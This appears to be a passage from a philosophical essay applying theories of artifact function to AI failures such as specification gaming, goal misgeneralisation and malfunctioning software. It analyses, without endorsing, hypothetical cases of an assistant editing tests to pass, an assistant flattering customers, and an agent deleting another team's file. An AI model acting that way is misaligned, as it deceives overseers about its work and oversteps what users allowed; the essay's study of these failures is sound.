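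The learning algorithm has a function of its own, which makes the controller's function harder to identify. Researchers reuse learning algorithms because these algorithms find behaviour that earns a high reward, whatever the reward is. This resembles the otter's mechanism for learning to eat whatever its mother eats. When the reward is for the height of the block's bottom face, the algorithm's function is to produce behaviour that raises that face. If the controller's function comes from the algorithm alone, then flipping the block fulfils that function.

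Millikan's theory allows an item to have several functions at once, so the arm can have both. It performed the nearer function of earning reward and failed at the more distant function of stacking. The researchers set up the reward only to get the arm to stack, which is a reason to judge it by the more distant function. Specification gaming in general fits this pattern.

Addictive drugs provide a biological parallel. Normally, a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections that produced the preceding behaviour. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines release dopamine without the usual reward. Garson and Papineau argue that this hijacked process selects behaviour in its own right, so the resulting habits have the function of seeking the drug. They also claim that Millikan's theory can't assign functions in this case. Roloff replies that it can, because the process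 is similar enough to normal learning for the habits to derive functions from the evolved learning system. The arm's training likewise strengthened whatever behaviour came before the reward signal, even though the signal no longer tracked what it was meant to track.

Roloff also distinguishes a broken device from one in the wrong surroundings, much as Baker does with the car that has no fuel. On both accounts, the learning algorithm worked normally but received a badly designed reward, while the controller's defect was in its own weights.

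The verdict then depends again on what the researchers intended. Without their intention, the only function left is the one that favours the flip. Millikan can say that intentions are not basic, because natural selection explains why they have functions. But anyone judging a particular controller must still find out what its designers wanted, despite the difficulties about hindsight and unranked aims, and history provides no independent check if the controller is the first of its kind.

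According to Roloff, Mihnea Capraru objects that direct and derived functions are two different notions. Roloff answers that a derived function only redescribes a direct one in a particular setting. Saying that this shade of brown is for hiding the chameleon means that the pigment mechanism is for hiding it by matching its background, and that the background is now brown. The answer works well for chameleons, but for artifacts the "background" is whatever somebody intends, so the content of the function still comes from a person's mind. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, instead proposes a single analysis for evolved and intended functions, adding to the historical account a condition about contributing to a goal.

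### Selection at different levels

Selection in AI development also happens outside weight updates. Developers may train several versions of a model and release one, and customers then keep some products and abandon others. Each process can favour a different effect. The table below shows this for an imaginary coding assistant.

| Where selection acts | What persists or spreads | What it might select for |
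|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Settings within one network | Passing the tests used in training |
| A developer's choice among models | The version the company releases and builds on | Writing code that reviewers judge correct |
| The market's retention of products | Assistants that customers keep paying for | Saving time, or giving reassuring reports |

Suppose the assistant passes a test by editing the test. If editing tests earned reward in training, this is a success by the standard that shaped its weights. It is a failure by the developer's standard if the developer chose this version because its code seemed correct. It may be either by the market's standard, depending on whether customers notice and care.

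Millikan's definition fits the developer's choice and the market better than it fits weight updates, because the developer's choice and the market can both lead to a model being copied. A company that chooses a model copies its weights onto many machines and may use it as the starting point for the next model. The copies exist because of what the model did when the company tried it out.

Different levels of selection can favor different behaviors, even within one research project. In the brick-stacking experiments, weight updates strengthened the flip, but Popov and colleagues later found reward designs that produced arms that stacked. If other laboratories copy one of those designs because it produces stacking, then stacking is a function of the arms they train, backed by a history of selection. An arm that flips bricks before anyone has trained one to stack them has no such history.

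Selection at a higher level is not always closer to what people want. Artiga discusses totem poles, which reinforce a group's identity although nobody in the group consciously intends this. If the group keeps making poles partly because they have this effect, reinforcing identity is one of the poles' functions. Likewise, if a company keeps reproducing an assistant because its flattery keeps customers paying, flattery is one of the assistant's functions on the historical account, even if the company and its customers would deny it. A version that flattered less would then be failing at something it was supposed to do.

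Sales figures alone wouldn't show that the market had selected for flattery, since the flattering assistant might also be the most accurate. Millikan requires a contrast. If customers abandoned assistants that were equally accurate but less flattering, that would be a reason to think flattery explained the product's survival. But it wouldn't show that the market's standard should override the developer's, because a history of selection doesn't determine who has the authority to set the standard.

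### Causal roles

Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to a chosen capacity of the system. One explains how the system does something by breaking that capacity down into simpler ones. In the water cycle, for instance, clouds have the function of producing rain. The theory leaves out both history and purpose, and it doesn't try to explain why the parts are there.

A part's function depends on which capacity is being analysed. Millikan's example is a washing machine, which cleans clothes but can also rattle the dishes in a cupboard and warm the room. An engineer could analyse any of these capacities. An engineer who wants to know how the arm earns its reward can say that turning the gripper has the function of raising the block's bottom face. This analysis explains the flip as well as it would explain a stack, which makes it useful for finding out how a controller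 works.

But on Cummins's account, a part can't malfunction. Its function is a disposition to do something under certain conditions. If those conditions hold and the part doesn't do it, the part lacks the disposition, and therefore the function.

This is easy to miss because people often describe systems with circuit diagrams and flow charts. As Millikan points out, the diagram that comes with a washing machine shows how its designers intended it to work, which may differ from how it actually works. An engineer who calls a part faulty based on the diagram is relying on the design as well as the part's causal role.

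According to Preston, artifacts have both proper functions, understood as Millikan's direct functions, and system functions, which are Cummins's causal roles. A plate has the proper function of holding food. It can also have the system function of catching water under a potted plant, or of pressing moisture out of tofu as part of a heavy stack, but being too light to press tofu doesn't make it a bad plate.

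This division handles unexpected uses well. If people start rehearsing job interviews with a customer-service chatbot, the chatbot acquires a system function without becoming defective if it is bad at them. But Preston leaves out derived functions because they reintroduce intentions. Without them, if an arm is the first of its kind and never stacks a block, it has neither a proper function nor a system function of stacking, so its failure to stack isn't a defect. This is a serious drawback in AI research, where first attempts often fail and researchers need to be able to describe them as failures.

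### Davies's objection

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that selection history can't account for malfunction any better than causal roles can. Hearts spread because they had a property that enabled them to pump blood, so Davies holds that the type natural selection favoured includes only things with that property. A heart that can't pump lacks the property and so doesn't belong to the type. The type's norm therefore doesn't apply to it, and it can't malfunction.

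Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, replies that the argument applies at most to items that were defective from the start. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed had the property when it became a member of the type, and Davies gives no reason why it should later lose its membership.

Sullivan-Bissett proposes two conditions for an item that was always defective to belong to a functional type. The item must have one of a range of physical structures, which can include some that don't work. It must also descend from an item that had a structure in this range, was able to perform the function, and was selected for performing it. For instance, people with Holt-Oram syndrome have a mutation in a single gene that often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Their hearts developed in nearly the usual way, so they are defective hearts, whereas a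 shapeless lump of tissue would not be a heart.

A language model that loses an ability during a later round of training resembles the heart that fails after sixty years. A controller that has only ever flipped blocks was defective from the start, so the two conditions are needed to classify it as defective. The condition about structure is hard to apply because one network can learn many different tasks, which is also the problem with Koslicki's repair test. Looking at how developers produced the controller would probably work better. If they copied a successful recipe for stacking but made a mistake in the reward, the result could count as a defective stacker. For an arm with no successful predecessors, the reply doesn't help, and the norm has to come from the designers' intention.

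### Joining history and intention

Artiga's dual-aspect theory combines history and intention in a single notion of function. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if:

1. the artifact belongs to a type that has been reproduced at least partly because its members performed F;
2. somebody with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

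An effect that meets only one of the two conditions is probably still a function, but a marginal one. Driving in nails meets both conditions for a hammer. Reinforcing group identity meets only the reproduction condition for a totem pole, and warding off the evil eye meets only the intention condition for an amulet. If a rock happens to block the wind, that effect meets neither condition, so it is not the rock's function.

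Artiga's reproduction condition is weaker than Millikan's because it doesn't require competitors. Artiga thinks an umbrella would have the same function even if it were the only model ever made. The control requirement excludes idle thoughts, so nobody can give the Eiffel Tower the function of a giant bird's nest just by deciding on it from a living room. Artiga also avoids counting the same function twice. On Millikan's theory, an umbrella has both a direct and a derived function of keeping off the rain, while on Artiga's it has one function that meets two conditions.

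Stacking is a marginal function of the first stacking arm, because the researchers intended it but nobody had yet reproduced such arms for stacking. It becomes a paradigm function once people copy arms because they stack. Nobody intended the arm to flip blocks, so flipping is a function only if weight updates count as reproduction. Artiga suggests that reproducing an artifact probably requires an agent with control over it. The researchers controlled the training run as a whole, but they didn't choose the individual updates, and nobody copied the arm because it flipped blocks. So it seems better to say that flipping was not a function of the arm. If weight updates did count, the arm would have two marginal functions, and the theory doesn't explain which should take priority when they conflict.

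Artiga gives users' intentions as much weight as designers'. Spencer Silver was trying to develop a very strong adhesive and instead invented the weak one used on Post-it notes. The notes' function now depends much more on how people use them, and on why manufacturers keep making them, than on Silver's original aim. But under the same rule, writing scam emails is a marginal function of the scammer's chatbot. Artiga can explain why this function is less central than answering customers' questions, but calling the scammer's use *misuse* requires a further standard for how people may use the chatbot.

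## Function from a communicated plan of use

The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas offer a standard by which the scammer's use of the chatbot is misuse. They derive an artifact's function from what people do with it.

A use plan is an ordered set of actions that someone takes with an artifact to reach a goal. *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes, 2003) describes the plan for a blow-dryer: fetch it, plug it in, switch it on, move it so that the warm air flows over your hair, switch it off, unplug it and put it away. The goal determines which steps matter. *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* (Houkes, 2008) points out that a driver has to release the handbrake, while somebody who only wants to listen to the car radio in the garage does not.

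On this view, designing means working out a use plan and passing it on. Designers often describe a new object too, but only because the plan needs one that doesn't exist yet. They pass plans on through manuals, advertisements and training, and sometimes through an object's shape, as when people can tell from a cup's handle where to hold it.

A communicated plan is harder to reinterpret afterwards than an intention. Designers may consider several plans during a project, but Houkes counts only those that reach users. Spencer Silver's weak adhesive failed under the plan to use it as a strong glue. Another designer then worked out and communicated a plan to use it for removable notes, and it succeeded under that plan. Similarly, if the stacking researchers offered their arm for turning boxes over, the flip would still be a failure under the old plan.

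### The ICE conditions

Houkes and Vermaas call their account of function the ICE theory, after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories from which it borrows. It states when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artifact. In the version that Houkes and Vermaas (2009) give in *Produced to Use*, the ascription is always relative to a use plan and to some body of evidence. A person justifiably ascribes the function of doing F if and only if:

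1. **Intention:** the person believes that the artifact has the capacity to do F, and that the plan achieves its goals partly because of this capacity.
2. **Causal role:** the person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
3. **Evolution:** the person has communicated the plan and vouched for these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

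The condition about intention ties functions to the goals of a plan, so a designer's private aims don't count. The designer of a laser-guided saw may hope that it will prove the designer's skill and win the company market share. Vermaas and Houkes deny that these are functions of the saw, because they are not goals of the plan offered to users. Suppose a company offers an assistant as a source of accurate answers, and the assistant's flattery keeps customers paying. Flattery could be one of the assistant's functions on the historical account, but it is not one relative to that plan.

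Some people can meet the causal-role condition more easily than others. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, explains that a new user can rely on a label or a demonstration, while an engineer will usually need scientific explanations and prototype tests. No such evidence could support the belief that a bundle of matchsticks can fly into space, so a mad designer can't give it that function by intending to build a spacecraft. An amulet's function is also less secure on this theory than on Artiga's, because people can ascribe it only if they have some justification for believing the amulet works.

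The third condition resembles evolution in that plans pass from designers to users and then between users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each step is an intentional communication, so the theory still relies mostly on intentions. The condition separates functions from side effects. People pass on plans for using cars to travel, but not for using them to make noise or pollute the air.

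Taken literally, the conditions prevent people from ascribing a function to an artifact that they know cannot perform it. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from a phone. Until the owner finds out, they can justifiably believe that the phone transmits speech. Afterwards they no longer believe this, so they could no longer ascribe that function to the phone. De Ridder therefore amends the condition about intention so that it is enough to believe that the artifact has *or should have* the capacity.

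This account provides a definite basis for saying what an artifact should do. If a car doesn't start, its owner can complain that it should, because competent engineers offered it as a means of transport. De Ridder contrasts this with a parent who regularly takes a child for a drive to get the child to sleep. If the child stays awake one night, the parent may be disappointed but has a much weaker claim that the car should have worked.

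### Proper use and effective use

Vermaas and Houkes assess use in two ways. Use is *effective*, or rational, if the user carries out a plan that is a sensible way to reach the goal. It is *proper* if the user carries out an accepted plan, which is usually one that recognised designers have communicated. These assessments can be combined in four ways:

| | Effective | Ineffective or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
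| Proper | Drying your hair with a blow-dryer as the manual describes | Running a bug zapper as instructed, if it attracts more mosquitoes than it kills |
| Improper | Soothing a baby with the blow-dryer's monotonous noise | Using the blow-dryer in the shower |

One of the two philosophers reports having soothed a baby this way. They suggest that warranty clauses about improper use are mainly aimed at cases like the shower.

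This account handles misuse better than theories that start from intention or selection history. Those theories first determine what an artifact is for, and then need a further rule about how people may use it. Houkes and Vermaas instead compare the plan a user carries out with the plan people accept. The scammer's chatbot may perform well, writing excellent scam emails, but the scammer is at fault for carrying out a plan that the company and the public reject.

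Users can depart from a plan by mistake or on purpose, and Vermaas and Houkes recommend a different remedy for each. The words "push" and "pull" on a door help people who want to open it correctly, while a mechanical closer stops people from deliberately leaving it open. For a chatbot, clearer documentation would help customers who misunderstand what it can do, but it wouldn't discourage scammers, so the company has to block them.

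A user is to blame only if the designer communicated the plan of use adequately. Houkes imagines a driver whose new car differs from the old one only in having a catalytic converter, and who keeps filling the tank with leaded petrol. The petrol clogs the converter and the car runs badly. The driver is at fault if they could have known about the change, but not otherwise. Likewise, a company that changes how its AI model behaves has a duty to warn customers whose existing ways of using it will stop working.

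The weakest part of the account is the idea of an accepted plan. *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre, 2015) reports that Houkes and Vermaas later defined proper use as carrying out a plan that a certain community considers acceptable. Their example is prisoners who escape on a rope made of bedsheets, which is an effective but improper use of the sheets. MacIntyre finds this arbitrary, because by that definition prisoners who escaped with a ladder or the key to the front door would be using those improperly too. MacIntyre also asks whether every unsanctioned use is improper, or only those that somebody has specifically prohibited.

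It seems best to count tolerated uses as accepted. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) observe in *Technical Functions* that people hardly object if somebody stands on a chair to change a light bulb, whereas ramming a shop front with a car is a crime. Using bedsheets to escape from prison is harder to classify because the rule against escaping is about prisoners and has little to do with sheets. A chatbot's usage policy is more specific, since the company can forbid using the chatbot itself for scams.

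### How a creative use becomes an accepted plan

Gardeners discovered that beer keeps slugs away from vegetables, and organic gardeners now recommend it for this, although breweries don't. Houkes counts these gardeners as designers. For him, "designer" and "user" are roles, and anyone who works out a use plan and communicates it is a designer, even if the plan involves only existing things.

A new plan can exist alongside an old one. People take an occasional high dose of aspirin for pain and a lower daily dose to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas treat these as two plans with different goals, so the same tablet is a painkiller under one and a blood thinner under the other. Both uses are proper, although aspirin was once only a painkiller.

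Not everyone who thinks of a new use has the standing to make it accepted. Houkes says that societies privilege the plans of professional designers "socially and legally, if not rationally", because they treat designers as experts and hold them responsible for what they communicate. An amateur's plan may work just as well, but other people have less reason to rely on it at first, though their own experience can eventually replace the designer's word as evidence. De Ridder accordingly allows a group of users to establish a proper function if their new use gradually becomes widespread and standard.

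Scammers could also exchange tips about a chatbot until they had an effective plan they all accepted. Writing scam emails would then be a function of the chatbot relative to that plan. It would still be misuse by the wider public's standards, but the ICE conditions don't determine which community's standards should count.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that what kind of thing an artifact is ultimately depends on how people use it rather than on its creator's design, so an AI-generated text can be law if people use it as law. Houkes and Vermaas also require somebody to communicate a plan of use and be able to justify it.

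### Plans for AI systems

A system's documentation usually describes what people can achieve with it and how. A usage policy rules out some goals and methods. A prompt adds the goal for a particular occasion and any conditions on how to achieve it. Together they form much of the plan that people can judge the system's behaviour against.

Vermaas and Houkes suspected in 2003 that their analysis was less suitable for software, because software designers might focus more on what a program does than on plans for using it. This is less of a worry for AI products that come with detailed instructions and policies. Houkes and Vermaas also remark that devices with ever more features, such as mobile phones, either belong to many definite plans or clearly belong to none. General-purpose chatbots raise the same worry, and the prompt often has to supply most of the detail of the plan.

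*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a case that shows why the plan of use matters. Caruana and colleagues studied a machine-learning system that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because its data came from hospitals that treated them aggressively. The predictions reflected these patients' chances with that treatment, but triage, which decides who needs care most, requires an estimate of their risk without it.

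Suppose a similar system gives a low score to a patient with asthma, and the hospital sends the patient home. In the following imaginary versions of this case, the output is always the same but the fault differs.

| The developer's plan | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the score to decide whom to admit | The hospital followed the plan, and the system worked exactly as built | Design error |
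| Give the score to a doctor, who also considers how much treatment the patient needs | The hospital let the score alone decide | Misuse |
| Use the score to decide whom to admit, after the developer has corrected it for the effects of treatment | The hospital followed the plan, but a fault in its copy made the system ignore the patient's asthma | Malfunction |

The case of misuse depends on the distinction between informing clinical decisions and driving them, which Ratti and Zuchowski take from the US Food and Drug Administration. If the developer had never told the hospital about this restriction, the hospital would be like the driver who could not have known about unleaded petrol, and the fault would lie in the plan or its communication.

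Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction roughly as the possibility that proper use is ineffective, which also covers the design error. Telling a malfunction from a design error requires comparing the artifact with its designers' description. The system in the first row matches its description, and the one in the last row doesn't.

### When the system chooses the means

A person drying their hair decides where to point the blow-dryer, but the stacking researchers left the choice of movements to the trained controller. Their plan was to put the blocks within reach, run the controller and get a stack.

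According to MacIntyre, Houkes and Vermaas hold that no plan can list every detail, and that a less detailed plan can be better because it can be adapted to changing circumstances. Normally the user's skill fills in the missing details. If an AI system fills them in instead, people can still ask whether its contribution serves the plan's goal and respects the accepted conditions on the means. Move 37 passes this test because the plan was to win at Go by the rules. The flip fails because it leaves nothing on top of the blue block.

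The ICE theory also gives a reason not to count flipping the block as a function of the arm, even though training selected it. Nobody had communicated a plan in which flipping the block served a purpose. The arm was not misusing itself either, since it was not a user carrying out a plan. The researchers' plan relied on the arm's movements, which did not do what the plan required.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that complex artifacts such as advanced AI systems can be expected to behave in ways their makers and users did not intend, and that this does not indicate a fundamental defect. Nothing within an artifact limits it to its intended functions. De Ridder similarly argues that nobody can discover any object's proper function by examining it apart from its designers, users and history, so the flip may follow from the arm's structure and still be a failure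 according to the plan of use.

The theory may not give the first stacking arm a function at all. Before seeing it stack anything, the researchers may have had little justification for believing that it could. Under De Ridder's amendment, they could say that it *should* be able to stack, but that belief needs justification too. And if they had told nobody else about their plan, Houkes would count their work as only a borderline case of designing. Under Neander's theory, the arm would have the function of stacking even if its designers only hoped that it would stack.

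Deleting another team's file was an effective way for the agent to free up storage, and Houkes, as a first approximation, leaves values such as safety and politeness out of the analysis of use plans. However, MacIntyre reports a further requirement that a plan's goals must not conflict with one another. If the user also wanted the other team's work to be preserved, deleting the file was a bad way to carry out the user's plan. If the user didn't care, only the standards of proper use count against the deletion.

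Some of these problems are smaller if the system describes its method before acting. A coding agent might propose deleting certain files, then wait for approval. The user could reject the proposal or make it part of the plan, so nobody would have to guess later what the user would have accepted.

### Preston's objection

Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, objects that Houkes and Vermaas's theory fails a test they set themselves. Houkes and Vermaas, like Artiga, want a theory of function to allow for malfunction and to cover innovative artifacts. They also want it to require some support for ascribing a function, and to distinguish lasting proper functions from more transient accidental ones.

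Preston argues that theories based on intentions rather than reproduction, including the ICE theory, can't distinguish proper functions from accidental ones. For example, gardeners who recommend beer against slugs can meet all the ICE conditions, and so can a brewer who sells it for drinking, so the conditions alone are no reason to call drinking the proper function and slug control an accidental one. Preston suspects that no theory can meet all four requirements, and would give up the one about innovation to preserve the social aspects of function.

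The best reply is that the ICE conditions determine what functions an artifact has relative to each use plan, and the social standing of the plans determines which of these functions are proper. For instance, Houkes and Vermaas say that a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, although people occasionally use it as one, because its other use plan is privileged. A plan's standing can vary by place. The Rhine is properly used to cool industrial plants along some stretches and for swimming along others.

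This reply concedes a good deal to Preston, because it uses a community's acceptance to distinguish cases that designers' intentions could not. But unlike Preston's theory, it still allows new artifacts to have proper functions. A new kind of robot arm has no established practice of use yet, so its plan gets its standing from the designers, whose role society already recognises.

### Purpose function and effect function

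Even an accepted plan can rely on a capacity that doesn't help to reach the plan's goal. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers of machine-learning systems document the capacity and the goal separately, using terms from the philosophy of technology. An artifact's *effect function* is the desired effect of its behaviour, and its *purpose function* is the state of affairs to which this effect is supposed to contribute. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to tighten or loosen screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A machine-learning system's effect function is typically to make predictions or classifications, and its purpose function might be triage.

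The proposal is part of a larger scheme modelled on drug development, in which researchers establish which patients and conditions a drug is useful for, and at what dose. Developers would similarly record a system's functions, the circumstances in which it is reliable, and how they measured its performance. They would also need evidence that the effect function serves the purpose function.

Ratti and Zuchowski describe several ways this can go wrong, none of which a high accuracy score would reveal. The purpose may be misguided, as when a system classifies photographs of faces to detect criminals, which established theories of crime give no reason to think possible. The effect may also conflict with what experts know. One system seemed to identify types of cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy, but many of the microbes had never been reported in human disease, and some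 were known only from extreme environments outside the body. Another team later invalidated the result. In the pneumonia case, the predictions could not be used for triage because they depended on the treatment that triage was supposed to allocate.

For the arm that flipped the block, the effect function was to raise the red block's bottom face, and the purpose function was to get the red block on top of the blue one. Writing this down in advance would have established that raising the face was only a means to that purpose, though it would not have prevented the flip.

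A stated purpose can still be incomplete. *Technological Understanding* (2025) draws a similar distinction between an artifact's direct aim and its ultimate aim, and describes the direct aim as an often partial approximation of the ultimate one, which may change over time. A developer could keep extending the purpose, from stacking bricks to testing an algorithm to publishing a paper. Houkes and Vermaas exclude private aims, which limits the purpose to the goal of the plan that the developer offers to users. If the developer offers the arm as a way to stack bricks, an arm that leaves a brick on the table hasn't fulfilled its purpose, even if the work leads to a published paper.

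## Function from the written specification

Engineers often write down what an artifact must do before they build it. If this specification settles what the artifact is for, nobody has to reconstruct what its designers had in mind. Computer programs seem well suited to this approach, because people can specify some of them exactly. But it can lead to the strange conclusion that software, strictly speaking, can't malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue for this in *On malfunctioning software*, because whatever looks like a malfunction is really a mistake in the software's design.

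### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues say that an artifact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the part it has to turn. An old, cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it moves every time but leaves the glass streaked.

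An artifact *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. Some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person using them. Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera performs its function, rather than as part of the function. If the function were to take pictures without burning anyone, overheating would be an ordinary dysfunction, but the function would also have to exclude smoke, foul smells, interference with other appliances and so on, and nobody could ever finish describing it. The agent that freed up shared storage by deleting another team's file misfunctioned if it could have found the space elsewhere.

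Pollution from petrol cars is unwanted, but it isn't a misfunction, because cars can't run on petrol without polluting. A car that squeals does misfunction, because cars can run without squealing. Floridi and colleagues add that pollution may come to count as a misfunction as clean vehicles become available at a similar cost. Likewise, a side effect of an AI system could become a misfunction when another system does the same job without it.

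Only an individual artifact, which philosophers call a *token*, can dysfunction, because it is judged against what other tokens of its type can do. If a whole line of ballpoint pens writes badly on most kinds of paper, each pen works as well as the others, and the fault lies in the design. Misfunction, by contrast, can affect a whole type. For example, one model of gas cooker lacked an adequate heat shield and tended to scorch the floor, which other cookers don't do.

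### From specification to running program

Floridi and colleagues illustrate the stages of making software with a program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). An error can enter at any stage.

| Level | In the factorial program | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of a whole number | The user needed a different calculation |
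| Function, in the mathematical sense | Takes whole numbers to whole numbers | The engineer defines it for all real numbers |
| Algorithm | For 0, return 1; for any other number, multiply it by the factorial of the number below | The algorithm adds instead of multiplying, so 4 gives 11 |
| Code | Instructions in the language C | The programmer types the wrong symbol |
| Physical implementation | A computer with enough memory | A memory chip fails |

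Suppose an engineer wants a program to calculate x × y but accidentally writes x + y. Every copy of the program adds, and none is less reliable than the others, so none dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues hold that, strictly, one should judge a copy against x + y, which it calculates correctly. The error is in the engineer's design.

If one copy behaves differently, they look for the cause outside that copy. The cause might be a hardware failure, such as a damaged memory chip. It might also be a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, mistranslating correct code. In that case the fault is in the compiler, and the same argument applies to the compiler's design.

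Misfunction is also hard to attribute to software. In 2008 an update to the game EVE Online used the same file name as the operating system's startup file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so there was no normal copy for comparison. Floridi and colleagues allow only that a *type* of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, by comparison with another type that meets the same general specification. If one word processor restarted whenever somebody indented text in a particular way and a comparable one didn't, the first would misfunction. Even then, they attribute the problem to design. Dewhurst's *Mechanistic miscomputation* argues similarly that a computer in good physical order does not miscompute just because its programmer made an error.

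The doubtful step is judging the copy against x + y. The specification was for multiplication, so if the specification determines the program's function, the program is supposed to multiply and doesn't. Floridi and colleagues themselves remark that if every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional as a *camera*, even though each one was a normal example of its model. Likewise, the program that adds is a normal example of its own code and a dysfunctional multiplication program. Whether it malfunctions depends on which level of the table supplies its type.

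On the strict view, the fault in the case of the arm that flipped the block was in the reward and not in the finished controller, but on Baker's conditions the controller malfunctioned too. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects who gets the blame, because if software never malfunctions, every failure not due to hardware is some engineer's mistake.

### Complete control and self-containedness

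De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject the argument in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, partly because of this consequence for engineers. They find that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first, *complete control*, is that engineers fully determine what a machine does by writing its software. The second, *self-containedness*, is that the software is a single unit containing everything needed to produce that behaviour.

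De Haas and Houkes argue that neither fits the way people now make software. Programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Creating and running a program also involves many people and many other programs, so its performance can vary, and often get worse, even without a hardware failure or design error. De Haas (2025) adds in *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the paper, that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

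The point about complexity is the weaker of the two, because a fault that nobody can find may still be a design error. The difficulty of finding it is mainly a reason not to blame the engineer. To illustrate the point about self-containedness, suppose two offices run identical copies of a booking agent. One office's supplier updates its website, and that office's agent starts booking the wrong dates. The new site works as designed, and the agent still does everything its designers promised for the old site. But one copy is now less reliable than the other, which Floridi and colleagues said couldn't happen. They could blame a particular component, as they do with the compiler, but here each component meets its own specification and only the combination fails.

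### What training adds

Engineers have even less control over a trained system, because nobody writes the final program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers can't fully predict or control how a model will behave.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct by showing that it matched the mathematical definition. No such proof is realistic for a network that recognises cats or translates English into Hindi, because nobody can define those tasks mathematically, which is why engineers use deep learning for them. Engineers can still verify particular properties, such as that slightly darkening a picture of a cat doesn't make the network classify it as a dog. But a list of such properties falls well short of a complete specification.

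The strict argument applies differently to the training program and the trained controller. The training program is ordinary code that people wrote, and if it computes the reward wrongly, we can call that a design error. The trained controller has no design of this kind between its specification and its weights. If we judged it against its own weights, as Floridi and colleagues judge the faulty program against x + y, it could never be wrong, because a network always computes whatever its weights determine. A controller that stacked, one that flipped and one that knocked the table over would all count as correct, so the standard has to come from a level above the weights.

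Training also makes it easier to find tokens that differ. Two runs of the same training code can produce different controllers if they start from different random numbers. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained simulated self-driving cars to ease traffic and scored them on commuting times, where scores closer to zero are better. For one training method, five runs had a median score of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one run must have gone far worse than the typical one. If the type is "controller produced by this training code", that run produced a dysfunctional token of the kind that Floridi and colleagues thought impossible for software. Copies of a single finished controller, however, are as alike as copies of any other program.

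### Flawed specifications and incomplete ones

In AI safety research, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) names two of these levels, using terms from Ortega and Maini (2018). The *ideal specification* is what the designer intended, and the *design specification* is what the designer implemented. The system's behaviour is a third level. The paper uses "specification" broadly, so for a system trained by reinforcement learning it covers the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward.

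The adding program's design specification differs from the ideal one, and the program behaves as designed. The flipped block is similar, because the arm did what the reward function rewarded. Ordinary software, on the strict view, departs from its design only when hardware or another program fails, but a trained system can do so when everything is working.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was correct. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward during training.

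In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. A learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Its competence distinguishes this failure from a loss of skill, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. An agent that had lost its skill would have kept falling into pits on the new levels, but the coin agent crossed them on its way to the wrong place. The two failures also need different remedies, since making an agent better at planning in unfamiliar surroundings may only help it reach the wrong goal.

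| Case | Ideal specification | Design specification | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty calculator | Multiply | Add | Adds |
| Flipped block | Put the red block on the blue one | Raise the red block's bottom face | Raises the face by flipping the block |
| Moved coin | Collect the coin wherever it is | Reward for the coin, which never moves in training | Goes to where the coin used to be |

The coin agent earned nothing once the coin had moved, so its behaviour can be classified as unintended from the reward alone, without asking the researchers what they wanted. The arm that flipped the block did satisfy its reward, so the same test would wrongly classify its solution as intended. A written specification is therefore much easier to use as the standard for goal misgeneralisation than for specification gaming, where the specification itself is at fault.

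The coin agent's specification is less clearly correct. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, says that an undesired goal can arise even from a correct specification. Google DeepMind's later paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), says that specification gaming arises from a *flawed* specification, which gives the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. Goal misgeneralisation, it says, can arise from an *underspecified* one, which fits several goals during training that later lead to different behaviour. The two descriptions agree if "specification" means only the reward in the first and includes the training levels in the second. The reward singled out the coin, but the levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to its location. Kenton and colleagues' broad usage supports the later description,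 which also shows researchers what to change.

Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to tell apart from a faulty reward in practice. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that goal misgeneralisation caused this, rather than a faulty reward. Testing this conjecture would require knowing how the reward scored such answers, or would have scored them.

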